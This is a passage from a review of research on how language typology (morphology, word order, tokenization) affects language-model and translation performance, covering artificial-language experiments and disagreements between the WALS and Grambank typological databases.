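Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so it can change with the tokenizer even if the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose a model needs 12 bits to predict *talossa*. If the tokenizer splits the word into two tokens, the model averages 6 bits per token and the perplexity is 2⁶ = 64. With three tokens, it averages 4 bits and the perplexity is 2⁴ = 16. Converting to bits per character corrects for this when the text is the same.

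Poelman and colleagues argue that no conversion works across languages, because the texts differ. In their invented example, a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on a Spanish question about playing chess. An English model has 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both are good translations, so which model looks better depends on the translation chosen.

This objection also applies to the earlier studies. Cotterell and colleagues added up the bits of each whole sentence, so their measure doesn't depend on the number of tokens, but it still depends on the translator. In Mielke and colleagues' data, several Bible translations in the same language vary enough to make small differences between languages unreliable, but not enough to explain all the differences.

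Arnett and Bergen took the absence of a significant difference as evidence that the gap had closed. Their *p* of 0.077 is weak support for that conclusion, because if there were no gap, a difference at least this large would turn up in only about one of every 13 repetitions. They also did not report the average gap before the scaling, so their results do not show how much it shrank. Four perplexities above 300, three of them for agglutinative languages, also distort the averages.

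Poelman and colleagues found that the analysis scripts for the tests of vocabulary efficiency had entered every measurement three times, which multiplies the test statistic by about √3 without adding information. Dividing by √3 reduces the statistic for token counts from 2.51 to about 1.45, which is no longer significant, and the one for Rényi entropy from 5.17 to about 2.98, which still is. Poelman and colleagues add that Arnett and Bergen treat high Rényi entropy as a defect, whereas the researchers who introduced the measure consider it desirable.

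These criticisms undermine the claim that the byte premium explains the gap. They do not show that morphology does.

### A gradient measure from neighbouring tokens

Poelman and colleagues also want to replace the two classes with numerical measures. Predicting the next token is easier when few tokens can follow the current one. The researchers therefore count the tokens that come before and after each token within words. Accessor variety is the number of different neighbours a token has. Entropic efficiency is the entropy of the distribution of those neighbours divided by the highest entropy possible, so it is near 1 when many neighbours are equally likely.

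Suppose *talo* is followed twice each by *ssa*, *sta*, *lla* and *lle*. Its accessor variety is 4. The entropy is 2 bits and the maximum for eight occurrences is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the efficiency is 0.67. If English *house* is followed seven times by *s* and once by *hold*, the variety is 2, the entropy is 0.54 bits and the efficiency is 0.18.

They averaged these values over each tokenizer's vocabulary, first on Europarl and then on web text in 63 languages. The table gives the efficiency as a percentage:

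| | Europarl | Web text | Web text, counting across word boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (fusional) | 16 | 33 | 71 |
| French (fusional) | 19 | 32 | 68 |
| German (fusional) | 26 | 44 | 73 |
| Finnish (agglutinative) | 37 | 49 | 72 |
| Hungarian (agglutinative) | 39 | 53 | 73 |
| Marathi (fusional) | – | 55 | 76 |
| Indonesian (agglutinative) | – | 30 | 65 |
| Thai (isolating) | – | 20 | 78 |

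On Europarl, the three agglutinative languages (Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian) have the highest values, and the fusional languages spread over a wide range below them. On web text, the classes overlap. Marathi scores higher than Finnish and Hungarian, while Indonesian scores lower than English. Comparing only the two class averages would not show this.

Values of this measure from different text collections are not comparable, since the value for English doubles between Europarl and web text. Thai has the lowest value when the count stops at word boundaries and the highest when it doesn't. Thai is written without spaces, so a separate program has to mark the word boundaries. Poelman and colleagues describe their numbers only as proxies for morphology as a particular tokenizer splits it. They did not test whether the numbers predict any model's performance, so their account of why agglutinative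 languages are harder to model remains a hypothesis.

### Typology and large translation models

The controlled studies used small models trained from scratch. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, gave up control over the training data to study large models that people use. They used the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's dedicated translation model for 202 languages. They also used Tower+, a 9-billion-parameter language model based on Google's Gemma 2, which Tower+'s developers trained further for translation in 22 languages.

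Both models translated 997 sentences from FLORES+, a test set with professional translations into over 200 languages. Hirak and colleagues first compared many language properties with the quality of NLLB-200's translations from English into up to 124 languages. Of 11 measures of morphological complexity, only word entropy and the entropy of dictionary forms correlated significantly with quality, though some of the 11 were available for only 33 languages. Two measures of word order had some of the strongest correlations. Quality was lower for languages with less predictable subject-object order and for languages with high head-finality, the share of phrases in which the main word comes after its dependents. Japanese, for example, is strongly head-final because its verbs follow their objects and its postpositions follow their nouns.

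For the main analysis they translated from seven languages (English, Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese) into 52, which gave 364 pairs. They scored each translation with chrF++, which measures how many short character sequences it shares with a human translation. They then predicted the scores from one factor after another. The factors were the source language, the amount of web text in the target language, whether the two languages share a script, and how closely they are related. For Tower+ they added whether its developers officially support the target language. Only then did they add word variety, measured by the moving-average type-token ratio, and head-finality. The table shows how much of the variation in scores the factors explain together, where 1 would be all of it:

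| Factor added | NLLB-200 | Tower+ |
|---|---|---|
| Source language | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Official support | – | 0.45 |
| Web text in the target language | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Same script | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Relatedness | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Word variety | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Head-finality | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Adding the two structural features raised the explained variation from 0.34 to 0.40 for NLLB-200 and from 0.67 to 0.71 for Tower+, a modest gain that is much smaller than the gain from script and amount of text. Head-finality had a significant effect in both models. A target language one standard deviation more head-final scored about 2.6 points lower with NLLB-200 and 3.1 points lower with Tower+, on a 100-point scale.

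Word variety had a significant effect only in Tower+, where it lowered scores by about 2 points. In NLLB-200, it improved the prediction when Hirak and colleagues added it before head-finality, but its effect was not distinguishable from zero once both factors were in the analysis (*p* = 0.16). Their conclusion still lists it among the properties that predict NLLB-200's quality, which their results do not support.

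The average number of tokens per word had no significant effect on the scores in either model after controlling for the other factors. This is some evidence against the idea that the structural effects come only from tokenizers splitting long words into many pieces.

Hirak and colleagues also tested beam search, in which a model keeps the few most probable partial translations at each step instead of only the best one. Raising the number from one to seven helped the models find translations to which they assigned higher probability, and with NLLB-200 this gain was larger for languages with high word variety or head-finality. The gain in chrF++ did not depend on either feature, so the researchers could not show that a wider search produces better translations for these languages.

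Some of the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because the 364 scores cover only 52 target languages, each appearing seven times with the same head-finality. The analysis allows for how closely source and target are related, but not for how closely the targets are related to each other. If the head-final languages in the sample belong to a few families, another trait that these families share could explain the result. The amount of web text is also only a rough guide to what the models trained on. chrF++ compares each translation with a single human version, so a language that allows many word orders may score lower because more of its correct translations differ from that version. As with perplexity, the score may not mean the same thing in every language.

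### Intrinsic difficulty or design

Shani and colleagues, who reviewed this literature in 2026, attribute performance gaps between languages more to design choices than to intrinsic difficulty. They argue that the gaps usually shrink when researchers equalize how text is segmented, how it is encoded and how much content the model sees. In their view, rich morphology hurts performance under one tokenizer or training budget but may hardly matter under another. They cite Park and colleagues' results as evidence.

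Shani and colleagues, like Arnett and Bergen, also appeal to human learning. Children acquire whatever language surrounds them, and researchers have not found that some languages are harder to learn overall. This is reason to doubt that any language is unlearnable or badly designed, but it is weak evidence about models, which learn from text alone and, as Shani and colleagues themselves note, without prior knowledge of sounds or meanings.

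The survey is less reliable on two points. Its claim that morphology predicts little once the data are equal relies heavily on Arnett and Bergen, and it does not discuss the objections of Poelman and colleagues. It also states that apparently no one has studied how the distance between syntactically related words affects modelling difficulty, although Mielke and colleagues tested this. Its conclusions therefore do not cover the finding on head-finality in large translation models, which held after controlling for data and script.

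A language's byte premium depends on its script, which has nothing to do with grammar, and on how many characters it needs to express something, which partly reflects its word structure. Poelman and colleagues therefore suggest reversing Arnett and Bergen's interpretation of their result. If scaling the data by the premium helps agglutinative languages, that may be because the premium is itself a measure of morphology. Whether needing more text is intrinsic to a language or reflects an unfair data budget is a matter of definition, so neither a perfect experiment nor data from more languages would settle it.

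Other disagreements come from the choice of measure. In the Bible studies, whether morphology predicted difficulty depends on whether the number of distinct words counts as a measure of morphology. How well tokenizers fit agglutinative languages depends on which boundaries one checks, and whether those languages form a group depends on whether one sorts languages into classes or places them on a scale.

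Mielke and colleagues used the same 21 Europarl languages and the same counting complexity measure as Cotterell and colleagues but got different results, apparently because their models were better. This suggests that the models caused at least part of the Finnish penalty reported in 2018. Researchers also disagree about whether splitting words at meaningful boundaries helps. Park and colleagues found that it did, whereas Arnett and Bergen found no link between perplexity and how well tokens align with those boundaries, and they cite studies on both sides, including conflicting ones for Korean. Paired training runs could settle how much of the gap the byte premium explains. For head-finality, the next test would be a larger sample of target languages and an analysis that accounts for their family relationships. Accounting for such relationships weakened the support for many of the proposed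 universals that Verkerk and colleagues tested.

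## Experiments with artificial languages

Real languages differ in many ways at once, and regression cannot control for all of them. Researchers therefore rewrite English or invent languages so that two training texts have the same content and length but differ in one property. If a model learns one version better, the difference must come from how its architecture (the network's design before any training) handles that property, a built-in tendency called an inductive bias.

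Most of these experiments use either recurrent networks or transformers. A recurrent network updates a running summary of the sentence as it processes each token, and an LSTM is a recurrent network that retains information for longer. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, can access every earlier token directly.

### Rewriting English

Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel (2021), in *On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages*, rewrote English and trained models to translate it into French. A program parses each sentence, moves the subject, object and verb, and can add case endings. The table applies this to one of their test sentences, with simplified endings:

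| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English | the president thanks the minister |
| Verb-final | the president the minister thank |
| Free order | thank the minister the president (or any of the other five orders) |
| Free order with case endings | thank the minister-OBJECT the president-SUBJECT |

The French translation is *Le président remercie le ministre* every time. In the third version nobody can tell who thanks whom.

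Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, had used this method on about 35,000 sentences of newspaper English. They removed a verb from each sentence and trained a small LSTM, with 150 hidden units in each direction, to predict whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural. Its predictions for the subject were correct 95.4 per cent of the time in SVO order, 90.6 per cent in SOV and 88.6 per cent in free order. In SOV sentences the object stands between the subject and the verb, and the network often mistook it for the subject.

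To test this explanation, they trained the network only on SOV sentences without an object. In these sentences the subject is both the first noun and the noun nearest the verb, so the network could learn either rule. On sentences with an object of the opposite number, accuracy fell to about 60 per cent, so the network had mostly learned to pick the noun nearest the verb. Unambiguous case endings raised accuracy to 99 per cent even when word order was free. Accuracy did not follow how common the orders are. OVS, which about 1 per cent of languages use, gave the highest subject accuracy (95.7 per cent), while SOV, the most common order, was among the worst.

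Bisazza and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with up to 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament and a standard six-layer transformer. On ordinary sentences, the order of the English hardly mattered when data were plentiful. Meaning often shows who did what, however, so they also wrote 7,200 test sentences like the one about the president, in which either noun could be the subject. They scored these with RIBES, which compares the order of words in the output with that in a human translation:

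| English source | 1.9 million pairs | 100,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb-final | 97.2 | 89.8 | 69.5 |
| Verb-final with case endings | 97.7 | 86.5 | 64.9 |
| Free order | 74.1 | 72.9 | 63.1 |
| Free order with case endings | 98.1 | 84.5 | 57.4 |

With 1.9 million pairs, case endings make up completely for free order. With 10,000 pairs, the version with free order and case endings scores 12 points below the plain verb-final one, and the endings do more harm than good. Endings multiply the forms of each noun, which recreates the data sparsity of Bender's Finnish example. Free order also hurts when data are scarce, since the two versions with endings differ only in order and the free one does worse. The correlation that Hirak and colleagues found for unpredictable word order in real languages is consistent with this, although they varied the target language and Bisazza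 and colleagues varied the source.

### Inventing languages

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the order of subjects, objects and verbs in English but left adjectives and prepositions in their usual places. White and Cotterell (2021) suspected that this favoured subject-verb-object (SVO) order, so in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* they invented their languages from scratch.

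White and Cotterell generated their languages with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for building phrases in which each rule has a probability. One rule might form a noun phrase from an adjective and a noun. The grammar has six switches, each of which reverses the order of one pair: subject and verb phrase; object and verb; sentence and complementizer (a word like *that*); noun phrase and adposition; adjective and noun; relative clause and noun. The switches produce 2⁶ = 64 languages, including one ordered roughly like English and another roughly like Japanese. The vocabulary consists of made-up words such as *fusbenders*.

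Flipping a switch does not change how likely the grammar is to build a sentence. A model that had learned the rules perfectly would therefore have essentially the same perplexity in all 64 languages, so any differences come from the model. White and Cotterell generated 100,000 sentences per language, divided them into ten sets and trained an LSTM and a transformer on each set. The LSTMs scored almost the same in every language. The transformers' scores varied considerably and were better with the head last for all six switches. They did about as well on the rare OVS order as on SOV. Real languages tend to put heads on the same side throughout, but this did not consistently improve the transformers' scores.

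The LSTM result conflicts with that of Ravfogel and colleagues, but the two experiments used different measures. Predicting agreement depends on finding a specific noun, while perplexity averages over every word, so a weakness with distant subjects could easily go unnoticed in the average.

Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models*, asked which models come closest to the distribution of word orders in the world. They used nearly the same 64 languages, with a switch for the position of case markers in place of the complementizer switch, and trained 23 kinds of model on 20,000 sentences per language (a tenth of them held back for testing). They then correlated low perplexity with the number of languages in WALS that have each combination of orders, based on 1,616 languages. The second column ignores differences between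 the basic orders of subject, object and verb:

| Model | All 64 languages | Within each basic order |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Transformer that also predicts phrase structure | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 3-gram model that also predicts phrase structure | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), shown ten examples | 0.07 | 0.15 |

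The two models that predict phrase structure build it in an order that psycholinguists consider close to human processing. They were also trained on the correct structure of every sentence, which gave them an advantage. Among the ordinary networks, those with poorer memory matched the world's languages better. Kuribayashi and colleagues take this as evidence that limits on human processing shaped word order. None of their models reproduced the ranking of the basic orders, which may instead reflect a human tendency to attend first to whoever performs an action.

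The 64-language grammar cannot produce VSO or OSV, because it always keeps the verb next to its object. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, instead used a categorial grammar, in which each word's category specifies what it can combine with. This grammar covers all six orders, and they used it to create 96 languages. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers and measured perplexity on short, medium and long sentences. Perplexity matched how common the orders are moderately well, most clearly for the simple recurrent networks. On longer sentences, the match was weakest for transformers.

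In *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026) used the largest design so far, combining all six basic word orders with five switches to make 192 languages. They trained a four-layer GPT-2-style transformer on ten independent sets of sentences per language. Perplexity again rose as more phrases put the head first. The position of relative clauses mattered most. Putting the clause before its noun, as Japanese does, lowered perplexity by 4 to 7 points, although about four times as many natural languages put it after the noun.

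The ranking of basic word orders changed with the amount of text. With 5 megabytes, SOV was the easiest. With 10 megabytes, the three orders with the verb before the subject were the easiest and SVO was the hardest. For SVO languages, even the advantage of head-final phrases appeared only by about step 100 of training. A ranking from one amount of data is therefore weak evidence about the architecture.

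### "Impossible" languages

Other researchers have asked whether models can learn patterns that no human language has. Noam Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If so, the models' success with real languages would be weak evidence about how people learn them.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by training GPT-2 small, which has just over 100 million parameters, on distorted English. Their starting text was BabyLM, a collection meant to approximate the amount of language a child hears. Some distortions shuffled each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule for each sentence length. Others reversed the sentence. A third group used a counting rule, which replaces the ending on a verb like *cleans* with a marker S and puts it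 four words further on:

> Control: *He clean S his very messy bookshelf.*
> Counting rule: *He clean his very messy bookshelf S.*

Random shuffles had the highest perplexity, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then by shuffles within small windows. Undistorted English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Reversed English was much closer to its control, and the counting rules made very little difference to perplexity. A finer test, which measured the surprisal of the marker itself, showed that the models learned the control rule better than either counting rule. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 benefits from information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together, and that shuffling destroys this locality.

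This contradicts the claim that models learn everything equally well, but the large gaps come from the least interesting cases. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), a commentary, points out that the hardest "language" was random and had no structure to learn, while several others were almost as easy as English. In a reply cited in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), Tim Hunter objects that Kallini and colleagues never compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. In the counting experiment, for example, the control rule, "directly after the verb", is also about position in the string, so it differs from the counting rule only in distance.

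Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, repeated the shuffling experiments in 12 languages from four families. They trained GPT-2 small on translations of the same sentences, about 10 million words in the English version. In 11 languages, the real version had lower perplexity than every shuffled one at every checkpoint. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. Perplexity did not separate real from shuffled languages when compared across languages, since real Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three tokens. Ziv and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended Kallini's method to nine languages and also found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages, with each language scoring much like its own impossible variants.

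Yang and colleagues also tested word orders that typologists have never found, such as "red three these houses" for "these three red houses". GPT-2's perplexity did not distinguish these from orders that do occur, but in a test of generalization the model did better on those that occur.

Larger models narrow many of these gaps. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the distorted English. The table shows how much higher perplexity was than on the matching control, in per cent:

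| | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker four words late | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Even-numbered tokens, then odd | 30.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models learn impossible languages about as well as possible ones. The result for the counting rule in Qwen2.5 fits that conclusion, but the 17 per cent gap for fixed shuffles does not. Llama and Qwen had already been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary English. Their scores therefore measure how easily a model trained on English adapts to scrambled English, and cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the earlier training.

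Small experiments of this kind can also give sharply different results. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss (average prediction error) of 0.83 for GPT-2 small on English and 1.81 on reversed English, whereas reversal barely hurt performance in experiments by Kallini, Jia and their colleagues. The 2026 result comes from one training run per language.

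### What synthetic text leaves out

The invented grammars don't encode meaning, so any noun can be the subject of any verb, whereas in real text *drink* makes *water* likely. Arzt and colleagues found that this changes which words are easiest to predict. In their artificial languages, subjects were the easiest and verbs the hardest, but the reverse was true when the same kind of model was trained on real languages. The languages of El-Naggar and colleagues also lack tense, agreement and words that belong to more than one category.

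The free-order language is unrealistic too. Bisazza and colleagues chose one of the six orders at random for each sentence, but Russian speakers who put the object first usually do so for a reason that comes from the conversation, and a model could learn to use it. Rewriting the sentences also adds errors. When the program rewrote English in the SVO order it already has, the transformer's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 38.3 to 37.7.

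The comparison with typology also has weak points. Kuribayashi and colleagues count each language once, so a large language family that shares one word order strongly affects the result. They note that a yes/no switch doesn't capture variation within a language.

### Is the architecture neutral?

A transformer scores differently on the same sentences when their word order changes, so it is not strictly neutral between languages. The bias does not simply favour English, since transformers did better with Japanese-like phrases in the artificial languages. On real text, however, the pattern reversed. Arzt and colleagues tested the Goldfish models, which Arnett and Bergen also used, on 68 languages. SVO and SOV languages were equally hard with 5 megabytes of training text, but at one gigabyte SOV languages needed about 10 per cent more bits for the same content.

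Arzt and colleagues attribute the advantage of SVO to data rather than architecture. Their evidence supports only the claim that preferences measured on artificial text do not carry over to real text. The SVO advantage persisted after they controlled for morphological complexity, the resources available for each language and the share of web text. They suspect that differences in text quality explain it, but they could not measure quality directly. An architecture that handles some property of real SVO text better would produce the same result.

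There is also reason to expect some bias toward real languages in general. Clark, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Linguistic Pressure for Uniform Information Density in Word Order*, trained transformers on ten languages and on reordered versions of them. The real orders were easier to predict than all the alternatives except two that sorted words by frequency. They find this unsurprising, because developers chose today's architectures and settings for their performance on real language. Bender described the same process as overfitting by researchers. If developers tested mostly on English, their choices could have favoured English in ways that experiments with made-up grammars would not reveal.

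The translation experiment is the most useful of these results for developers who call a method language-independent. The claim held for free word order and case endings with nearly two million sentence pairs, but failed with 10,000, which is more than many languages have.

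## Checks of typological databases against each other and against text

To compare their artificial languages with real ones, Arzt and colleagues took word-order labels for the real languages from WALS, Grambank and a database of pidgins and creoles. They left out languages with missing values or values that did not fit their yes/no switches, and they warn that a single label may hide variation within a language. Many of the studies described so far depend on such labels. Researchers have tested how reliable the labels are by comparing the databases with each other and with counts from text.

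### Why WALS and Grambank disagree

Baylor, Ploeger and Bjerva (2023), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Typological Databases in NLP*, compared a few features that appear in both databases. WALS gives each language one label for the order of subject, object and verb, such as VSO. Grambank has three yes/no questions, on whether the verb comes first, in the middle or last. If WALS has VSO and Grambank has a "yes" only for verb-first, the match is exact. If Grambank also has a "yes" for verb-last, the match is soft, because the WALS order is one of several in Grambank. If Grambank has a "yes" only for the other two positions, there is no match. The table shows agreement in per cent:

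| | Word order, exact | Word order, soft | Adjective and noun | Numeral and noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 78 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| Australia | 0 | 100 | – | 100 |
| Eurasia | 61 | 98 | 73 | 95 |
| North America | 80 | 100 | 57 | 71 |
| Islands from Indonesia to Polynesia | 73 | 96 | 93 | 88 |
| South America | 8 | 100 | 67 | 98 |
| All languages | 58 | 98 | 80 | 93 |

The word-order percentages are consistent with a sample of 511 languages, in which WALS and Grambank match exactly for 297, match only softly for 204 and contradict each other for 10. Baylor and colleagues attribute the soft matches to a difference in purpose, since WALS lists the dominant order and Grambank lists every order that occurs.

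Grambank's *Feature GB133* asks whether the verb comes last. It tells coders to count only "pragmatically unmarked" orders, which speakers use without special emphasis or contrast. *Feature GB131* and *Feature GB132* apply the same rule to verb-first and verb-medial orders. In *Determining Dominant Word Order*, written for WALS, Dryer calls an order dominant if it is more than twice as common in texts as the next most common one. Where he has no counts, he accepts a grammar's statement that an order is basic or neutral.

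Irish shows how both databases can be right and still differ. Dryer classes it as VSO because of sentences like *Léann na sagairt na leabhair* (literally "read the priests the books"). Grambank's coders ignore auxiliaries and record the position of the main verb. In *Tá Séamas ag oscailt an dorais* ("is James at opening the door"), the main verb comes between the subject and the object, so they also record Irish as having verb-medial order.

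WALS can also have more word orders than Grambank, as it would for Macushi, a language of Brazil. One linguist describes object-verb-subject as its basic order and says that speakers use subject-object-verb to highlight the subject, but her text counts show that the two orders are about equally common. In WALS, Dryer follows the counts and gives Macushi no dominant order. A coder who followed Grambank's instructions and the linguist's description would record only the order with the verb in the middle.

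Coders do not always follow the instructions, either. The Grambank page for the verb-last question gives Mangarrayi, an Australian language, as an example of a "yes", but describes its verb-last order as occurring in pragmatically marked clauses. The page's rule counts only unmarked clauses, so the answer should be no, unless "marked" is a misprint.

Most mismatches come from the different rules and are not contradictions, since only 2 per cent remain under soft matching. However, soft matching is lenient. In Nez Perce, a language of the north-western United States, all six orders are neutral, so Grambank has three "yes" answers and any order in WALS would match.

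Grambank's published totals also suggest that the 58 per cent figure for exact agreement is too low. Its coders answered yes 470 times for verb-first order, 1,109 times for verb-medial and 1,014 times for verb-last, a total of 2,593 for about 2,340 languages. If every language has at least one neutral order, only about one in nine can have a second, but two in five have an extra order in the comparison with WALS. The 511 languages compared may be unusually flexible, or the matching procedure may have counted something else, such as the WALS class without a dominant order, as an extra order. Either way, 58 per cent is a poor estimate of how often the two databases agree in general.

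Grambank places a larger share of languages than WALS between adjective-first and noun-first order. WALS's *Feature 87A* lists 373 languages with the adjective first, 879 with the noun first and 110 (8 per cent of these three groups) with no dominant order. Grambank's *Feature GB193* lists 514 with the adjective first, 1,237 with the noun first and 321 (15 per cent) with both orders. The two databases cover different languages, which may explain part of the difference, but Grambank's coding instructions also overlap. Coders should enter "noun first" if most adjectives follow the noun, and "both" if some adjectives precede it and some follow, and French meets both conditions.

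Some disagreements between the databases are errors. Baylor and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Frans Plank, who checked the WALS values for German and found a "non-negligible proportion" of them problematic. Other disagreements probably arise because questions that look alike in the databases are actually different. On reduplication, the repetition of all or part of a word, the databases agreed for 20 per cent of languages overall and for no languages in three of the regions, which is hard to explain by separate mistakes.

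### French adjectives in seven treebanks

Baylor and colleagues also counted the order of nouns and adjectives in several treebanks of the same language. The last column applies Dryer's two-to-one rule to their figures for French:

| Text in the French treebank | Noun first | Adjective first | Class under Dryer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, non-fiction | 67% | 33% | Noun first |
| News, Wikipedia | 61% | 39% | No dominant order |
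| Speech | 44% | 56% | No dominant order |
| Law, news, Wikipedia | 67% | 33% | Noun first |
| Speech (second treebank) | 34% | 66% | No dominant order |
| Medicine, news, non-fiction, Wikipedia | 72% | 28% | Noun first |
| Blogs, news, reviews, Wikipedia | 66% | 34% | No dominant order |

A share of 67 per cent is just over twice the remaining 33, while 66 per cent is just under twice 34, so a difference of one percentage point can change the label. Two treebanks usually differ by more than that. Dryer wrote that further text counts would probably change the class of some languages.

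Most French adjectives follow their noun. *Order of adjective and noun*, Huber's chapter in APiCS, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, illustrates this noun-first order with *la maison rouge* ("the house red"). APiCS's *Louisiana Creole/Order of adjective and noun* adds that in this creole, as in French, far fewer adjectives go before the noun than after it, but those few are among the most frequent, such as the words for "good", "big" and "little". Counting the adjectives in a dictionary will therefore show that French puts the noun first. In running text, the result depends on how often people use these few common adjectives, which are probably frequent in conversation.

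Researchers often summarize such proportions as entropy, which for two orders is

> *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of one order. It is 0 if speakers always use the same order and 1 bit if they use both equally. For the first French treebank, *p* = 0.67 and *H* = 0.67 × 0.578 + 0.33 × 1.599 = 0.91 bits. For the second spoken one, *p* = 0.34 and *H* = 0.34 × 1.556 + 0.66 × 0.599 = 0.92 bits. The entropies are almost the same, although the first treebank mostly has the noun first and the other mostly has the adjective first. Entropy measures how much the order varies but not which order is more common.

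Kahane, Peng and Gerdes (2023), in *Word order flexibility*, report head-initiality and flexibility for 138 languages. Head-initiality is the percentage of phrases of a given kind in which the head comes first. Flexibility is twice the distance from that percentage to 0 or 100, whichever is nearer. Two French treebanks differ in head-initiality (67 and 34) but have similar flexibility (66 and 68).

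Both numbers also depend on how finely researchers divide the phrases. Suppose a language always puts adjectives after the noun and numerals before it, and both are equally common. Counted together, they have a head-initiality of 50 and a flexibility of 100, as if speakers chose freely. Counted separately, each has a flexibility of 0. (Kahane and colleagues write that a finer division gives higher flexibility, but under their formula it can only lower the value or leave it unchanged.)

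### The argument for gradient measures

Levshina, Namboodiripad and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why we need a gradient approach to word order* that linguists should expect variation in every language and treat differences between languages as differences of degree. They want researchers to report the share of each order, or the entropy of word order, alongside word-order labels or instead of them.

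Levshina and colleagues' main evidence is that languages form a continuum with no natural place for a boundary. In online news from 31 languages, they measured how often a noun subject came before a noun object. Subject-first order was more common in all 31, but its share rose gradually from flexible languages such as Lithuanian, Hungarian and Tamil to rigid ones such as Norwegian, Danish and Swedish. In 123 treebanks, they found a single large cluster, with 25 to 50 per cent of phrases head-final, rather than the two groups that the labels "head-initial" and "head-final" suggest.

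Categories also influence what linguists study. Databases include features that divide languages neatly into two groups, but they usually leave out the position of adverbials, which varies more. Researchers who use such categories drop languages that fit neither group, as Arzt and colleagues did with some. They can keep these languages if they use numeric measures instead. Levshina and colleagues used 30 of the news collections to compare the entropy of subject-object order with how well case forms reveal which noun is the subject. Clearer case forms went with freer order across the whole range, a pattern that would not show if languages were only divided into those with and without case.

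Gradient measures can also detect change within a language. In Pitjantjatjara, spoken in central Australia, the most common order is traditionally SOV. One study found it about twice as common as SVO, but in a later study of teenage girls, SVO was 50 per cent more common than SOV. An experiment with several generations found that younger speakers used more SVO but that word-order entropy was roughly the same at every age, so the preferred order was changing while word order stayed about as free.

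The label for the order of subject, object and verb is also weak because it describes clauses in which the subject and object are both nouns. Levshina (2025) found in 150 treebanks that such clauses with the verb last are infrequent even in languages classed as verb-final. Dryer similarly notes that in speech the subject or object, or both, is usually a pronoun or missing. He considers it more useful to classify the order of object and verb separately from the order of subject and verb.

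### Practical obstacles

Gradient measures need enough text to give stable results. Levshina and colleagues drew samples of 20 to 2,000 clauses from treebanks of 30 languages and measured how word order entropy changed with sample size. Entropy varied a great deal in small samples and settled at about 500 clauses, a modest requirement for a language that has a treebank.

Measures taken from text also need annotation, which for most large text collections means using an automatic parser. Levshina and colleagues compared automatic annotations with treebanks in 11 Indo-European languages and found that the entropies for four kinds of phrase differed by about 0.05 on average. This error is small next to the differences between languages, but all 11 languages have treebanks to train a parser on, so the error may be larger for languages without them.

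Word-order counts depend on the kind of text. In Russian, the verb came before a noun object in 83 of 100 clauses from fiction, 83 of 100 from online news and 39 of 100 from conversations. The difference remained after Levshina and colleagues allowed for the length of the objects and whether they were living things. Under Dryer's rule, written Russian puts the verb before the object, while spoken Russian has no dominant order. Most treebanks contain only writing. In the version of the treebank collection they examined, just 22 of the 111 language varieties included any speech or signing.

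Counts also depend on the annotators' decisions. In most English treebanks, 1 or 2 per cent of adjectives follow their noun, but in one treebank of questions about flights the figure is 31 per cent. Baylor and colleagues traced this mainly to dates such as "April twelfth", where the annotators had tagged *twelfth* as an adjective. French is mostly head-final under Universal Dependencies but 76 per cent head-initial under the alternative scheme that Kahane and colleagues use. In *dans la maison* ("in the house"), Universal Dependencies treats the noun as the head, so the head comes last, while the other scheme treats the preposition as the head, so it comes first. A researcher who uses head-finality to predict a model's performance, as Hirak and colleagues did, has to choose between such schemes.

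The largest obstacle to checking databases against text is coverage. Grambank covers more than 2,400 languages, while Universal Dependencies covered 138 in the version that Kahane and colleagues used, up from 10 in 2015. Of those 138, 65 are Indo-European and 21 have fewer than 1,000 words of text.

### A gradient dataset and its first test

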